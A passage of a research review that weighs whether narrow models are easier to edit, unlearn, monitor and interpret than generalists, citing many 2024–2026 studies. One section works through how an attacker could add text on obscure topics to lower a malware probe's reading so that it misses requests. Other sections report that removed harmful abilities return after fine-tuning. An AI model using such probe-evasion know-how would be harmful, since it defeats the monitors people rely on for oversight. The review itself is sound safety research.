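Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge in Superposition*, extended ROME's formula from one edit to many. ROME chooses the change to W that least disturbs the existing keys, which replaces the plain overlap k₁·k₂ with

p(k₁, k₂) = k₁ᵀC⁻¹k₂ / k₁ᵀC⁻¹k₁

where C is the sum of kkᵀ over the existing keys. The effect is to discount directions that many keys share. After n edits, an original fact's value has moved by the sum of p × u over all of them. Earlier edits suffer in the same way from later ones. If p were zero for every pair, developers could go on editing forever without any loss.

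Hu and colleagues then measured the overlap p between pairs of 128 subjects in 11 models from the GPT-2, GPT-J, Pythia and Llama families. They found overlap in every layer of every model. Most values were close to zero, but a few were very large, usually those between related subjects. In the first layer of four models, the poet Vladimir Mayakovsky and the dissident Vladimir Bukovsky had an overlap above 0.95. An edit in that layer that changed Mayakovsky's native language to French would also change Bukovsky's.

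They also reported a scaling law, based on eight models from three families. Within each family, larger models tended to have less overlap, so the paper recommends trying edits on "larger language models with sparser architectures". This is a drawback for small specialists, because shrinking the model would make edits less precise. *Massive Editing for Large Language Models Based on Dynamic Weight Generation* (2025) reports a similar pattern. After 10,000 edits, established editing methods did markedly worse on Phi-2, with 2.7 billion parameters, than on two models with 6 and 8 billion. The paper attributes this to Phi-2's smaller capacity, though the three models also differ in design and training data.

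The scaling law is weaker evidence than it sounds. Hu and colleagues summarised overlap by its kurtosis, which is high when a distribution has a sharp peak and heavy tails relative to its spread. Kurtosis does not measure the spread, so it could rise without the typical overlap shrinking. Their plots of individual overlaps are more convincing because they look cleaner in larger models. The larger models in each family are also wider, so the trend is roughly what the 1/√d rule predicts. But every model was a generalist, so the study does not show what happens if developers keep the width and narrow the training data, which is the case premise 3 depends on.

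Overlap between related facts may be a bigger obstacle for specialists. *Related Knowledge Perturbation Matters* (2025) found that the first edit in a sequence survived much less well when the last edit concerned the same subject than when it concerned a different one. The linear-memory account explains this result. These methods take the key from the subject, so two facts about one subject have nearly the same key. A model that knows a great deal about a few software libraries would have this problem constantly, even if it knew little else.

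### Thousands of edits in a row

Hu and colleagues concluded that superposition is the fundamental reason repeated editing fails. That conclusion now looks too strong, because newer algorithms can make far more edits to the same kinds of model without first reducing the overlap between keys.

In *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared edits made one at a time with the same edits made all at once. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, the established methods MEMIT and AlphaEdit broke down after about 2,000 successive edits, but making 10,000 edits in a single batch still worked. The model and the facts were the same, so overlap alone cannot explain the difference.

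Their explanation is that successive edits make the weights grow, and they proved upper limits on this growth. The limit rises in proportion to the number of edits for methods that ignore earlier edits, and with the logarithm of that number for methods that protect the keys of earlier edits. Their own method has a constant limit. It computes each target value from the original model, then subtracts the change earlier edits have already made at that key.

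In the worked example, suppose the thousand edited keys also overlap by 0.1 with one another, and all the edits push in the same direction. If the developer fixes the targets in advance, early edits move later facts part of the way to their targets, so the later edits get smaller and smaller. The unedited fact then moves by 1 unit in total instead of 100. This prevents a runaway collapse, but the unedited fact may still be wrong because it moves as far as an edited fact does.

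Their results are consistent with this. On Qwen3-8B, 98.8% of edits were in effect after 1,000 edits and 91.3% after 10,000, while accuracy on a general-knowledge test fell only from 72.5% to 70.5%. Locality, which is meant to measure whether answers to unrelated prompts stay the same, was 11.3% after 1,000 edits and 8.8% after 10,000 on one of the two benchmarks. Strict scoring may partly explain these low figures, since locality fell only slightly between 1,000 and 10,000 edits. Even so, a model can keep its general abilities while many individual answers change.

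Other recent methods keep edits away from directions where they would do damage. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*, linked a model's general abilities to the dominant directions of its weight matrices, and made up to 20,000 edits while protecting those directions. *More Edits, More Stable* (2026) found that a normalisation step makes successive updates almost perpendicular, so early edits help stabilise later ones. *Orthogonal Representation Editing* (2026) used facts of a single form, such as the capitals of countries, and removed the meaning shared by all these facts from each edit. This cut the edits' similarity to the shared meaning to a sixth of MEMIT's, and 92% of the edits took effect. Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *SCAN*, confined edits to sparse circuits and preserved scores on general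 benchmarks after 3,000 edits.

These results support premise 3 in one sense, since edits that interfere less do work better. They also weaken the case for narrow models, because developers can get much of the benefit by choosing better edits to a generalist.

### Edits to mixture-of-experts models

Gu, Wei and colleagues (2026) found in *MoEEdit* that a mixture-of-experts design makes editing harder, even though only a few experts process each token. The layer adds up the outputs of several experts, so the others can dilute a change to one. The change also alters the activity that reaches later layers, whose routers may then choose different experts.

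In one study, researchers made 1,000 edits to Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses 8 of 128 experts per token in each layer, and checked which experts later layers chose for prompts that should not have changed. After ordinary fine-tuning, the old and new choices had 25–31% of their experts in common. The overlap was 87–90% with the researchers' method, which restricts each expert's changes to directions that a sample of other prompts doesn't use. About 99% of the edits took effect, and the score for leaving other facts alone fell from 84.5% to 81.0%, compared with 41.4% after fine-tuning.

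The method did less well on GPT-OSS-20B, where 96% of edits took effect but only 44% carried over to rephrased prompts. It also needs a lot of computation for large jobs. *Scalable Knowledge Editing for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs via Tensor-Structured Updates* (2026) points out that the computation needed to update experts one by one grows with both the number of edits and the number of experts. Dividing a network into experts does not isolate edits by itself, so Gu and colleagues had to add the isolation, using a technique that AlphaEdit had already applied to ordinary models.

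### Overlap and forgetting

Developers also change models by training them on new tasks, which can make them forget old ones. In *Sparsity, Superposition, and Forgetting*, Wasilewski, Woźniak and colleagues (2026) studied whether overlapping features are forgotten first. They trained a small artificial network on a sequence of tasks, each with its own set of known features. The network had fewer dimensions than any single task had features, so the features had to overlap. During training, they also replayed some examples from earlier tasks.

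For each feature, they tracked its strength (the length of its direction) and how much other features' directions overlapped with it. They then fitted an equation to predict which features would weaken. Features that were both weak and heavily overlapped lost the most. Strong features mostly survived even when their overlap was high. Less frequently active features overlapped more with others, but this did not always lead to more forgetting.

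If real models behave similarly, reducing overlap would mainly protect weak features. In a coding assistant, these might be facts about rarely used libraries, while its knowledge of common syntax would survive either way. The exact shape of the relationship is uncertain because the equation comes from flexible curves fitted to a toy network.

### Removing an ability by further training

Removing all of a model's knowledge of virology is a larger job than editing a single fact, since many different prompts may draw on that knowledge. The simplest form of unlearning reverses ordinary training by adjusting the weights to make the model worse at examples of the unwanted ability. This also harms other abilities that depend on the same weights, so many methods also train the model to maintain its performance on a second set of examples. Other methods disrupt the internal activity that hazardous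 topics produce in the model.

Das and Roy (2026), in *Where, What, and How to Forget*, tried to reduce the harm by accounting for overlap. They compared a model's activity on hazardous questions with its activity on harmless questions about the same topics, and swapped activity between the two to find the parts of the network that mattered. They then identified the directions that distinguished hazardous questions from harmless ones, removed only the part of those directions that did not overlap with directions the model used for ordinary tasks, and trained the model further under similar restrictions.

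On Qwen3-8B, this method lowered the average score on tests of hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity from 62.1% to 38.9%, while the model kept 95.8% of its performance on general benchmarks. Reversing ordinary training across the whole network gave a similar score of 39.8% but kept only 87.4% of general performance. Guessing would score 25% on these four-option questions, so the model could still use some hazardous knowledge even after the better method.

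They also measured how much the hazardous directions overlapped with the useful ones, on a scale from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (the useful directions fully contain the hazardous ones). The overlap ranged from 0.19 to 0.32 across three models and three subjects.

One of their comparisons comes close to testing premise 3 directly. At a hazardous-knowledge score of about 43%, the model kept 95.7% of its general performance when the updates avoided the useful directions, and 94.8% when they didn't. The gap was only about one percentage point, though it widened with more aggressive removal. Restricting the changes to a small part of the network seems to have mattered more than avoiding overlap. Allowing changes to 5% of the parameters instead of 1% lowered the hazardous score by a further 2.4 points but lowered general performance by more than 4 points.

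Fu, Duan and Cai (2026), in *SCALPEL*, report even more selective removal. They trained small additions to a model's weight matrices to make it unable to tell right answers from wrong ones on a chosen task, with a penalty for changing its activity on general text. In Llama-3.2-1B, accuracy fell by 0.20 for translation, 0.21 for common sense, 0.20 for analogies, 0.28 for moral reasoning and 0.43 for a test of working out whom a sentence refers to. The model's average score across 24 kinds of task was 0.50 before the changes and between 0.47 and 0.50 after them. Across six models, common-sense accuracy fell by 0.10 to 0.38, again with little change in the average score.

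Each task had 200 to 400 examples, with a tenth used for testing, so a fall of 0.20 amounts to only four to eight questions. An average over 24 tasks can also hide serious damage to one closely related ability. Fu and colleagues take the success of very small additions as evidence that each ability occupies only a few dimensions. They cite the weaker results from larger additions as further support, but a larger addition can do anything a smaller one can, so the weaker results probably reflect how well the training worked.

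### Removing an ability by pruning

Pruning removes an ability by setting selected weights to zero. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) used pruning to find out which abilities a model stores in separate weights. They estimated each weight's contribution to harmful responses by multiplying the weight by its gradient, which measures how sensitive the response's probability is to that weight. They then zeroed the weights that contributed most, except those also important for ordinary tasks.

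Removing about 0.0005–0.001% of the weights sharply reduced harmful responses, even under attacks designed to bypass the models' refusals. For a model with 8 billion parameters, that is 40,000 to 80,000 weights. Scores on knowledge, mathematics and coding tests changed little. The largest loss was in following instructions, partly because the pruned models refused more often, including on some harmless questions about finance.

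Orgad and colleagues found that different kinds of harmful output depend largely on the same weights. Pruning the weights they identified from malware requests also reduced hate speech and instructions for physical harm. The pruned models could still recognise harmful requests and explain why they were harmful, so producing harmful content depends on partly different weights from understanding it.

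Orgad and colleagues call an ability separable if pruning can reduce it sharply with little damage to the rest of the model, and entangled if each reduction brings a proportionate loss elsewhere. Factual knowledge, which they tested with the same method as a control, was not separable. This suggests that the result for harmful responses is not simply a product of the method.

This is a problem for the argument from absent ability, which requires the model to lack dangerous knowledge. The weights that separated most cleanly from the rest of the model support a tendency to produce harmful answers, and most of the knowledge behind those answers remained. A coding assistant pruned this way might refuse to write malware, or produce gibberish if an attacker suppressed the refusal, yet still retain knowledge of how malware works. Das and Roy lowered scores on knowledge tests with modest side effects,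 but they targeted particular hazardous subjects and rewrote weights instead of zeroing them, so the two findings are compatible.

Separability also depends on training, and was much greater in models that had been through safety training than in models that had only learned to predict text. Orgad and colleagues followed OLMo-3-7B through its stages of training. At first, pruning seemed to work only by making the model refuse. A deeper separation appeared when the developers trained it to prefer acceptable answers to harmful ones, so a generalist gained a cleaner division without becoming narrower. Separation was also stronger in larger models, so the evidence favours larger models over smaller ones here, as it does with single facts.

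### Why removed abilities come back

Das and Roy briefly retrained models on hazardous subjects after different unlearning methods had lowered the models' scores on the hazardous-knowledge tests to about 40%. The scores of all the models recovered, and Das and Roy's own method slowed the recovery but did not stop it. Orgad and colleagues similarly found that fine-tuning on a small set of harmful examples largely restored harmful responses, although some imitated the form of a harmful answer without containing usable information.

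The most likely reason is that these methods mostly damage the connection between a model's knowledge and its answers. The pruned models could still explain harm, which shows that much of the relevant knowledge was still there. Because more than 99.99% of the weights were unchanged, further training has only a small break to repair. Ordinary training is good at this because it strengthens whatever remaining pathway leads to the right output.

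Overlap with useful abilities probably also helps removed abilities return. Das and Roy spare the part of the hazardous directions that the model also uses for ordinary tasks, because removing it would damage performance on those tasks. Later training may be able to rebuild the hazardous ability from that part, though they did not test this explanation. If it is right, greater overlap forces developers to either leave more of the hazardous ability in place or do more damage to useful ones, and better algorithms cannot fully remove this trade-off.

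Even after complete removal of the hazardous details, a generalist would still know a lot of ordinary biology and chemistry, so it could relearn those details more easily than a coding model trained without either subject. How much more easily is an empirical question, and Roland and colleagues used unlearning as a baseline when they tested their removable modules. The difference matters most for models with downloadable weights, because anyone can retrain those. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can refuse to fine-tune it on hazardous material.

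## Monitoring and steering a model through its internal activity

Developers can also control a model without changing its weights, by monitoring its internal activity with probes or altering that activity with steering. According to premise 3, both should work better when features interfere less. The arithmetic partly supports this, but most of the failures researchers documented in 2026 seem to have other causes.

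### How overlap causes false alarms

Suppose a coding assistant has a malware probe that reads 1, plus noise, when a request plainly asks for malware. The noise is typically 0.11, as in the earlier worked example with a width of 4,096, and the alarm goes off above 0.5. Two other features each overlap with the malware direction by 0.3, about twenty times a typical random overlap. The first, network programming, is active on one request in ten, and the second, biological viruses, on one in 10,000. When either is active, it adds 0.3 to the reading, and noise then pushes the reading above 0.5 about 3.5% of the time.

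| Type of request | Number per million | Alarms at threshold 0.5 | Alarms at threshold 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request for malware | 1,000 | 1,000 | 997 |
| Network programming | 100,000 | 3,500 | 15 |
| Biological viruses | 100 | 4 | 0 |
| Everything else | 898,900 | 3 | 0 |

*Assumes normally distributed noise and at most one of the three named features active in each request.*

At the lower threshold, only 22% of alarms are correct. Removing biology from the model would prevent about four false alarms and leave the other 3,500, which come from a subject the assistant needs for its job. Raising the threshold to 0.7 prevents nearly all the false alarms, but the probe then misses more disguised requests. It catches a disguised request with a malware signal of 0.6 only 18% of the time, down from 82% at the lower threshold.

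Retraining the probe is a better solution. The developers can make its direction perpendicular to the one for network programming, which removes less than 5% of the malware signal. Ordinary training tends to do this anyway if the examples include plenty of harmless network programming. It won't remove an overlap with biology if the examples contain no biology, so the overlaps that remain after training are mostly with rare features, which seldom cause problems by accident.

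An attacker could deliberately exploit negative overlaps between features. Two active features that each overlap with malware by −0.3 would lower the probe's reading for a plain malware request to about 0.4, and the probe would then miss the request 82% of the time. The attacker might only have to add text on two obscure subjects. A narrow model represents fewer obscure subjects, which is probably the best argument for premise 3 in monitoring. How much this matters depends on how many strongly negative overlaps real models have.

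### Why steering has wider side effects

Steering changes the reading of every overlapping feature, rare or common, on every request, whereas a rare feature seldom disturbs a probe.

Most of these changes are tiny unless the developers steer strongly. Suppose feature directions are random, both networks have a width of 4,096, and the developers add ten times a feature's natural value. About 690 other features then rise by more than half their natural value in the network with a million features, compared with about 7 in the network with ten thousand. If the developers add five times the natural value, practically no feature rises that much in either network. Having fewer concepts therefore reduces the side effects of strong steering, but developers can also reduce them by steering less strongly.

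Moderate steering can make a generalist more accurate. In *CorrSteer*, Cho, Wu and Koshiyama (2026) selected sparse-autoencoder features that were more active when a model answered correctly, and set the steering strength to each feature's average value on correct answers. On a general-knowledge test, this raised the accuracy of Gemma-2 2B from 52.2% to 55.5%, while fine-tuning raised it to 55.8%. Of the answers that steering changed, 21% became wrong, compared with 41% for fine-tuning. Features chosen for one test also improved accuracy on another in 10 of 12 combinations. But in mathematics, steering lowered average accuracy from 54% to 40%, and results varied widely between runs.

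### Features with the wrong labels

A second language model usually labels sparse-autoencoder features after seeing texts that activate them. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* tested some of these labels in Llama 3.1 8B, using public autoencoders with about 32,000 features per layer. Some features behaved as labelled. One responded to coffee in English, German and Japanese, and increasing its activation changed the model's completion of "My favorite drink is" from a margarita to coffee.

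Another feature, labelled "references to coffee", responded to the letters "coff", including those in "coffin". When the researchers turned it down and prompted the model with a sentence about a funeral, the model used words such as "casket" instead of "coffin". A feature labelled as Morocco responded to "mor" in "morsel" and "morals", and one labelled as exposure to hazards also responded to exposure in photography.

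The coffee feature is consistent in what it detects and what it changes. It represents a piece of spelling, and these failures occur because its label is wrong, although they look like interference between unrelated concepts. A model that had never read about funerals might have the same feature, and nobody would notice the wrong label. Narrowing a model can therefore make a bad label look accurate without making the feature any cleaner.

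Other labels were wrong in different ways. One feature was labelled as climate change but was active on more than 96% of tokens. Five features in one layer had labels about coffee. To compare them, the researchers chose ten words or phrases to suit each label. Only two of the five features responded to their own list more strongly than the other four features did. The autoencoder had probably split one concept into several features, which is a fault of the tool.

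Shi and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained autoencoders whose directions barely moved from their random starting values. These autoencoders scored close to fully trained ones on several standard evaluations, so a good score is weak evidence that a feature matches something the model has learned.

Steering strength caused separate problems. At a strength of 5, a feature for coffee's effects on health made the model name coffee as its favourite drink. At 6 the model named tea first, and at 8 its grammar began to break down. A tennis feature produced soccer at a strength of 1 and tennis at 2. The tennis result might be real interference, since the directions for different sports probably overlap. If so, a model trained only on sport would still have it, because the overlap is between related concepts. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* gives examples rather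 than failure rates, so it doesn't show how often each cause is responsible.

### What makes a concept steerable

Developers can also find a steering direction without an autoencoder, by comparing the model's activity on two sets of examples. In *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026) paired a desired and an undesired answer to each question and averaged the difference in activity between them. They then measured how quickly each model's preference for the desired answers grew as they increased the steering strength, using six models and 38 multiple-choice datasets covering personality traits, truthfulness and safety.

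One simple quantity predicted the results well:

signal-to-noise ratio = (length of the average difference)² / (variance among desired answers + variance among undesired answers)

The ratio is high when the two groups of activity are far apart and each is compact. Its correlation with steerability was 0.76, or 0.74 after controlling for the dataset.

To find out why, they built artificial activity from known directions, combining one target feature with a random selection of others. The ratio was closely related to how well the estimated direction matched the true one (rank correlation 0.91), only weakly related to the number of other features active at once (−0.33), and unrelated to the largest overlap between any two features (−0.01). This is consistent with the earlier arithmetic, in which noise depends on how many features are active, not on how many the network stores.

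The artificial test is only indirect evidence against premise 3. It included no behaviour to steer, so it shows what the ratio measures but not what makes steering succeed. The largest overlap also concerns only one pair of features, so it gives little information about the rest.

If the main concern is finding the right direction, developers should check their examples first. Suppose every malware request in a coding assistant's examples is also rude. The difference between the model's average activity on malware requests and on harmless ones will then mix malware with rudeness, even if the model stores the two in perpendicular directions. More examples of the same kind won't help, because the malware requests will still all be rude, but adding some polite malware requests and some rude harmless ones will. Removing unrelated concepts from the model wouldn't fix the problem.

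### Steering through a route the model does not use

A direction can steer a model effectively even when the model makes little use of it. *Does the Model Use the Feature?* (Che and Li, 2026) re-examined a published feature that tends to be active when Gemma 2 2B reads an unfamiliar name. Turning this feature up at the published strength raised the share of questions the model declined to answer from 33% to 79%. This increase does not by itself show that the feature causes the model to decline when no one is steering it.

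The published method adds a vector about twice as long as the activity, which takes the feature far beyond any value it has on ordinary text. Che and Li instead set the feature, at the last token of the name, to a high value within its natural range. The model declined only 1.5 percentage points more often, which is indistinguishable from no change. When they set the feature at the same token to the extreme value the published method reaches, the model declined 12 points more often.

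They also copied the feature's value between matched questions about known and unknown names. If the feature caused the model to decline, copying its value from a question about an unknown name should make the model decline the matching question about a known one. Copying in this direction produced only 12% of the natural difference between the two kinds of question. Copying in the other direction removed 7% of that difference, and neither result was clearly different from zero.

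A direction in a model's internal activity can also produce a behaviour without being necessary for it. In Llama 3.1 8B, Che and Li found a direction by averaging the differences in activity between known and unknown names. Copying its natural value produced 89% of the difference in declining, but removing it eliminated only 7%. In Gemma, copying a direction found in the same way produced 27% of the difference, and removing it eliminated 61%. Perhaps other parts of the Llama model carry the same information and make up for the loss. A developer who suppressed a direction like Llama's to prevent a harmful behaviour might leave the behaviour almost unchanged.

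The effect also depends on where developers apply the change. Removing a refusal direction at every layer and token lowered refusals by 45 points, compared with 6 points when it was removed at one layer and token.

Overlap could still partly explain the effect, because a very strong push also moves many overlapping features, some of which may produce it. Che and Li did not test this. They did find a case where control closely followed the model's own computation. A set of 147 features for subject–verb agreement in Pythia-70M produced and removed about 95% of the natural difference. Pythia-70M is a small model trained on broad text, so this kind of control doesn't require a narrow model, at least for a simple grammatical rule.

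### A narrow observer for a general model

Developers may be able to narrow the monitoring tool instead of the model. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025), in *Resurrecting the Salmon*, trained sparse autoencoders on a layer of the general-purpose Gemma-2 while it processed about 195,000 medical questions and answers. They compared these with autoencoders that had the same number of features from Gemma Scope, a public set that Google DeepMind trained on broad text.

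The medical autoencoders explained 15–20% more of the variation in the model's activity. Their features included ones for infectious mononucleosis, fractures of the femur and loss of taste. On similar text, the general autoencoders found features for the word "often", the articles "a" and "an", and forms of the verb "get". The medical autoencoders' remaining error was also harder to predict with a linear formula, which suggests they missed fewer features.

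An autoencoder trained on broad text uses most of its limited number of features for patterns common to all kinds of text. Training one on medical text instead frees features for medical concepts that the model already represented. The benefit comes from restricting the autoencoder to one subject, which does not change the amount of interference inside the model. Part of the gain may also come from the uniform format of the medical examples, which O'Neill and colleagues chose so that few features would go to formatting.

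A narrow observer can miss what falls outside its subject. An autoencoder trained on programming might explain ordinary requests to a coding assistant very well but miss an attempt to get virology information from it. O'Neill and colleagues mention a related result, in which autoencoders trained on general text had no features for refusal but ones trained on chat did. *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting* (2025) examines adapting an existing general autoencoder to a new domain instead, which might avoid a trade-off between breadth and detail.

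The features that autoencoders learn also vary between training runs. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders with about 131,000 features each on one part of Llama 3 8B. They changed only the random starting weights and found that 30% of the features matched between autoencoders. If a safety monitor depends on one feature, retraining the autoencoder may not produce that feature again, however narrow the subject.

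### Networks built to be readable

Researchers have also tried to make the network itself easier to read. In the OpenAI paper *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained language models in which most weights were exactly zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. Each neuron could therefore connect to only a few others, which made the network less likely to spread a concept across many neurons.

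Researchers tested sparse and ordinary models on 20 simple programming tasks, such as closing quoted text with the right kind of quotation mark. For each task, they deleted as much of the network as they could without losing performance and called the remainder the circuit. The sparse models' circuits were about one-sixteenth the size of those in ordinary models with the same overall loss.

The circuit for quotation marks had 12 nodes and 9 connections. One early neuron detects a quotation mark, and another detects whether it is single or double. A later component finds the opening mark and copies its type to the point where the quoted text should close. A different circuit computed how deeply lists were nested by averaging a signal over the preceding text. From this, the researchers predicted that a very long list would weaken the signal and cause an error. It did, and ordinary models of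 similar capability made the same mistake.

This comparison bears on premise 3. Gao and colleagues trained all their models on Python code alone, so the ordinary models were narrow too, but their circuits were still sixteen times as large as those of the sparse models. Training on one subject did not make the models readable in the way that sparse weights did.

A second experiment supports this conclusion. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained small models on short children's stories and made the neurons sparse instead of the weights. Each layer had 8,192 neurons, but only 8 could be active on any token. To test readability, they asked another language model to describe a neuron and then use the description to predict when the neuron would be active. Guessing would score 50%. The predictions were 87% accurate for the sparse model and 61% for an ordinary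 model with the same loss. An ordinary model with as many neurons as the sparse one scored 67%. Most neurons in the ordinary models were hard to describe even though children's stories are a very narrow subject.

These results seem to conflict with Cammarata's finding that most neurons in a large generalist have one main function. But the tests were different, and the ordinary networks here were tiny. Perhaps small networks have to combine more concepts in each neuron than large ones do, which would be another reason to doubt that small specialists are easier to interpret.

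Small circuits can also be misleading. In the LessWrong post *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (February 2026), Drori mostly reproduced the finding that sparse models have smaller circuits, but also found that the deletion method can create a circuit for a task the model never learned. Drori made up a nonsense task in which the correct next word was "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. A circuit of about 30 nodes was more than 95% accurate on it, compared with about 10 nodes for the real task of choosing "he" or "she". Some circuits also failed completely on sentences that the full model usually got right. Drori concludes that the deletion method is flawed, but leaves open whether sparse training is worthwhile.

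In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) studied one weight at a time instead of using the deletion method. They set a weight to zero, recorded which predictions changed, and had a language model write a short rule for when the weight mattered. They then checked the rule on new text.

| Model | Training text | Nonzero weights with a reliable rule |
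|---|---|---|
| Sparse model from Gao and colleagues | Python code | 15% |
| Sparse model from Drori | Simple stories | 9.6% |
| Ordinary model from Drori | Simple stories | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M, an ordinary model | Broad text | 0.4% |

The two models from Drori have the same design and training text, so the difference between them is due to sparsity. The two ordinary models give a rough comparison of narrow and broad training. The narrow one did slightly better, but the gap is within about two standard errors and the models differ in other ways. Even in the best sparse model, 85% of the nonzero weights had no reliable short explanation.

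The main obstacle is the amount of computation sparse models need, which Gao and colleagues estimate at 100 to 1,000 times that of ordinary models of similar ability, for both training and use. Larger sparse models offer a better trade-off between ability and readability, as OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* also explains, but Gao and colleagues had difficulty keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 survey, still describes that limit as a challenge.

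Sparse neurons may add less overhead than sparse weights. In the models that Korznikov and colleagues trained, cutting the number of active neurons from 64 to 8 required about 2.3 times as many neurons in total to keep the same loss. Those were five-layer models trained on children's stories, so the estimate may not hold for a useful coding assistant.

Gao and colleagues think their method is unlikely ever to produce a leading model, and suggest using sparse models to study ordinary ones. They trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with connections that translate activity between the two. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change to the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to write a single quotation mark. The effect was weaker in a second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon.

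One proposal is to train a sparse companion to the generalist model on a narrow but important set of situations, such as those involving deception or refusal. Developers could then use this specialist for monitoring and keep the generalist for the work. So far the method has worked only on simple punctuation in a four-layer model, and deception may not have as compact a circuit as punctuation does.

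## Can a narrow model be built that matches a generalist?

Premise 5 is that narrow systems can do the work at acceptable cost. A developer can build a single narrow model by training it from scratch on narrow data, extracting it from a generalist, or training it on nearly everything except the dangerous subjects. These options differ in cost and in how narrow the resulting model is.

### Why a narrow skill may need broad training

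Michaud and colleagues constructed a task on which training from scratch on narrow data fails, although such training looks like the cleanest option. The task uses parity, which is whether a list of zeros and ones contains an odd or even number of ones.

Take the four bits 1 0 1 1 and two switches, A and B. When only A is on, the correct answer is the parity of the first two bits, which is odd. When only B is on, it is the parity of the last two bits, which is even. When both are on, it is the parity of all four bits, which is odd. A network that can do the two simple tasks can solve the composite task, where both switches are on, by combining their answers, since an odd number plus an even number is odd.

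The real experiment had four simple tasks, each using 4 of 64 bits, and a composite task using all 16 of those bits. The researchers trained 40 networks on equal shares of all five tasks, and 27 learned the composite task within two billion examples. Those 27 typically needed fewer than 200 million. None of 40 networks trained on the composite task alone learned it within two billion examples.

The likely reason is that a network that has found 15 of the 16 bits in a parity task still does no better than guessing, so training gets almost no signal about how to improve. There are about 490 trillion ways to choose 16 bits from 64, but only about 640,000 ways to choose 4. The simple tasks are therefore much easier to learn, and a network that has learned them only has to combine their four answers to solve the hard one. The simple tasks acted as a curriculum even though the researchers presented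 all five tasks at once.

Networks with two hidden layers learned the composite task more often than networks with one (27 of 40 compared with 19) and much faster. This fits the explanation, because the first layer can compute the simple parities and the second can combine them. But even the one-layer networks trained on the mixture did better than networks trained on the composite task alone, so some of the benefit must have another source.

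Michaud and colleagues call the task fairly contrived and note that self-driving cars don't need to learn from a broad collection of text. The breadth that helped was also limited, because every simple task in the mixture was a component of the composite task. A coding assistant may need English, arithmetic and logic before it can learn to program well, but nothing in this experiment suggests that it needs virology. In practice, nobody has a complete list of what programming depends on, so developers who leave out something essential may only find out when training stalls.

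### Cutting a specialist out of a generalist

If a skill needs broad training, developers could train a generalist first and narrow it afterwards. They can prune it by deleting whole neurons that the wanted task doesn't need, then train it a little more to repair the damage. They can also use distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a larger model's output probabilities.

Michaud and colleagues first tried pruning on networks that had learned two separate families of parity tasks. They estimated how much removing each neuron would change the loss on the wanted task, and deleted the neurons with the smallest effect first. Even after they pruned as far as the wanted task allowed, a little more training could often bring back some of the unwanted one. How often this happened depended heavily on the network's random starting weights. When they first trained the networks with a penalty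 that pushes whole neurons towards zero, they could prune further, and could not recover the unwanted task at any level of pruning.

Their next narrow task was recognising handwritten even digits. The general network had two layers of 1,200 neurons and recognised all ten digits with 98.7% accuracy. The researchers looked for the smallest network that could reach 97% on even digits and measured how much data it needed. Pruning worked better than both distillation and training from scratch. With fewer than 25 hidden neurons, only aggressive pruning consistently reached 97%.

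In their language-model experiments, Michaud and colleagues built narrow models to predict the next token in Python files. They pruned Llama-3.2-1B, a general model with about a billion parameters, and trained it further on Python. They compared it with models of the same design that they trained from scratch or distilled from a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. At a given size, the pruned models needed much less data to reach the same loss. But this comparison leaves out the data originally used to train Llama. The pruned models kept what Llama had learned from that data, while the others started from random weights. Pruning is therefore efficient for someone who already has a generalist, as Michaud and colleagues say, but the result doesn't show that building a narrow model from scratch takes few resources.

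They also found that, after a moderate amount of further training, deleting random parts of the model worked about as well as deleting the parts that seemed least important for Python. Careful selection should have helped if the model kept its Python skills in separate neurons from its other skills. A better selection method might still find such a separation.

They tested the pruned language models only on Python, which they acknowledge as a limitation. For the argument from absent ability, the most important missing result is how the models perform on other subjects, because a pruned model could predict Python well whether it had lost its knowledge of virology or kept most of it.

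Siam, Tausif-Ul-Islam and colleagues (2026) found in *Exploring the Limits of Pruning* that the choice of neurons does matter. They took four models already specialised in mathematics or code and deleted the neurons that were least active on the target subject compared with conversation and questions about a passage. This consistently preserved more of the target skill than random deletion. When they instead deleted the 10% of neurons most specific to the target subject, the models lost the skill completely, while their answers on the other tasks changed much less. Siam and colleagues seem to have compared selective and random deletion before any repair training, whereas Michaud and colleagues compared them afterwards. Both results could be right if further training makes up for a poor choice of neurons.

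Pruning neurons made even these specialised models much worse at coding. Deleting about 35% of the neurons in the feed-forward blocks lowered a 7-billion-parameter coding model's score on a programming test from 85% to 43%, and further training raised it only to 68%. A 1.5-billion-parameter model fell from 63% to 7% and recovered to 31%. The larger model used 26% less memory and ran 19% faster after pruning. On other tasks, Siam and colleagues measured how closely the pruned model's answers resembled the original's. This measure counts a different but equally good answer as a loss, so it is weak evidence that the models had forgotten anything.

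A translation specialist may also need many general abilities. *Extracting Small Translation Specialists from LLMs by Aggressively Pruning Experts* (2026) describes a method that works well by keeping the experts that a mixture-of-experts model uses most during translation. It attributes this result to the remaining network preserving broadly useful abilities, such as following instructions and producing stable output, as well as mappings between particular languages. If so, the extracted specialist has narrower knowledge than its parent but many of the same general skills.

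### Leaving subjects out of the training data

Developers can also keep broad training data and filter out only the dangerous part, which Casper called a blacklist approach. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training language models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, with and without text related to biological threats.

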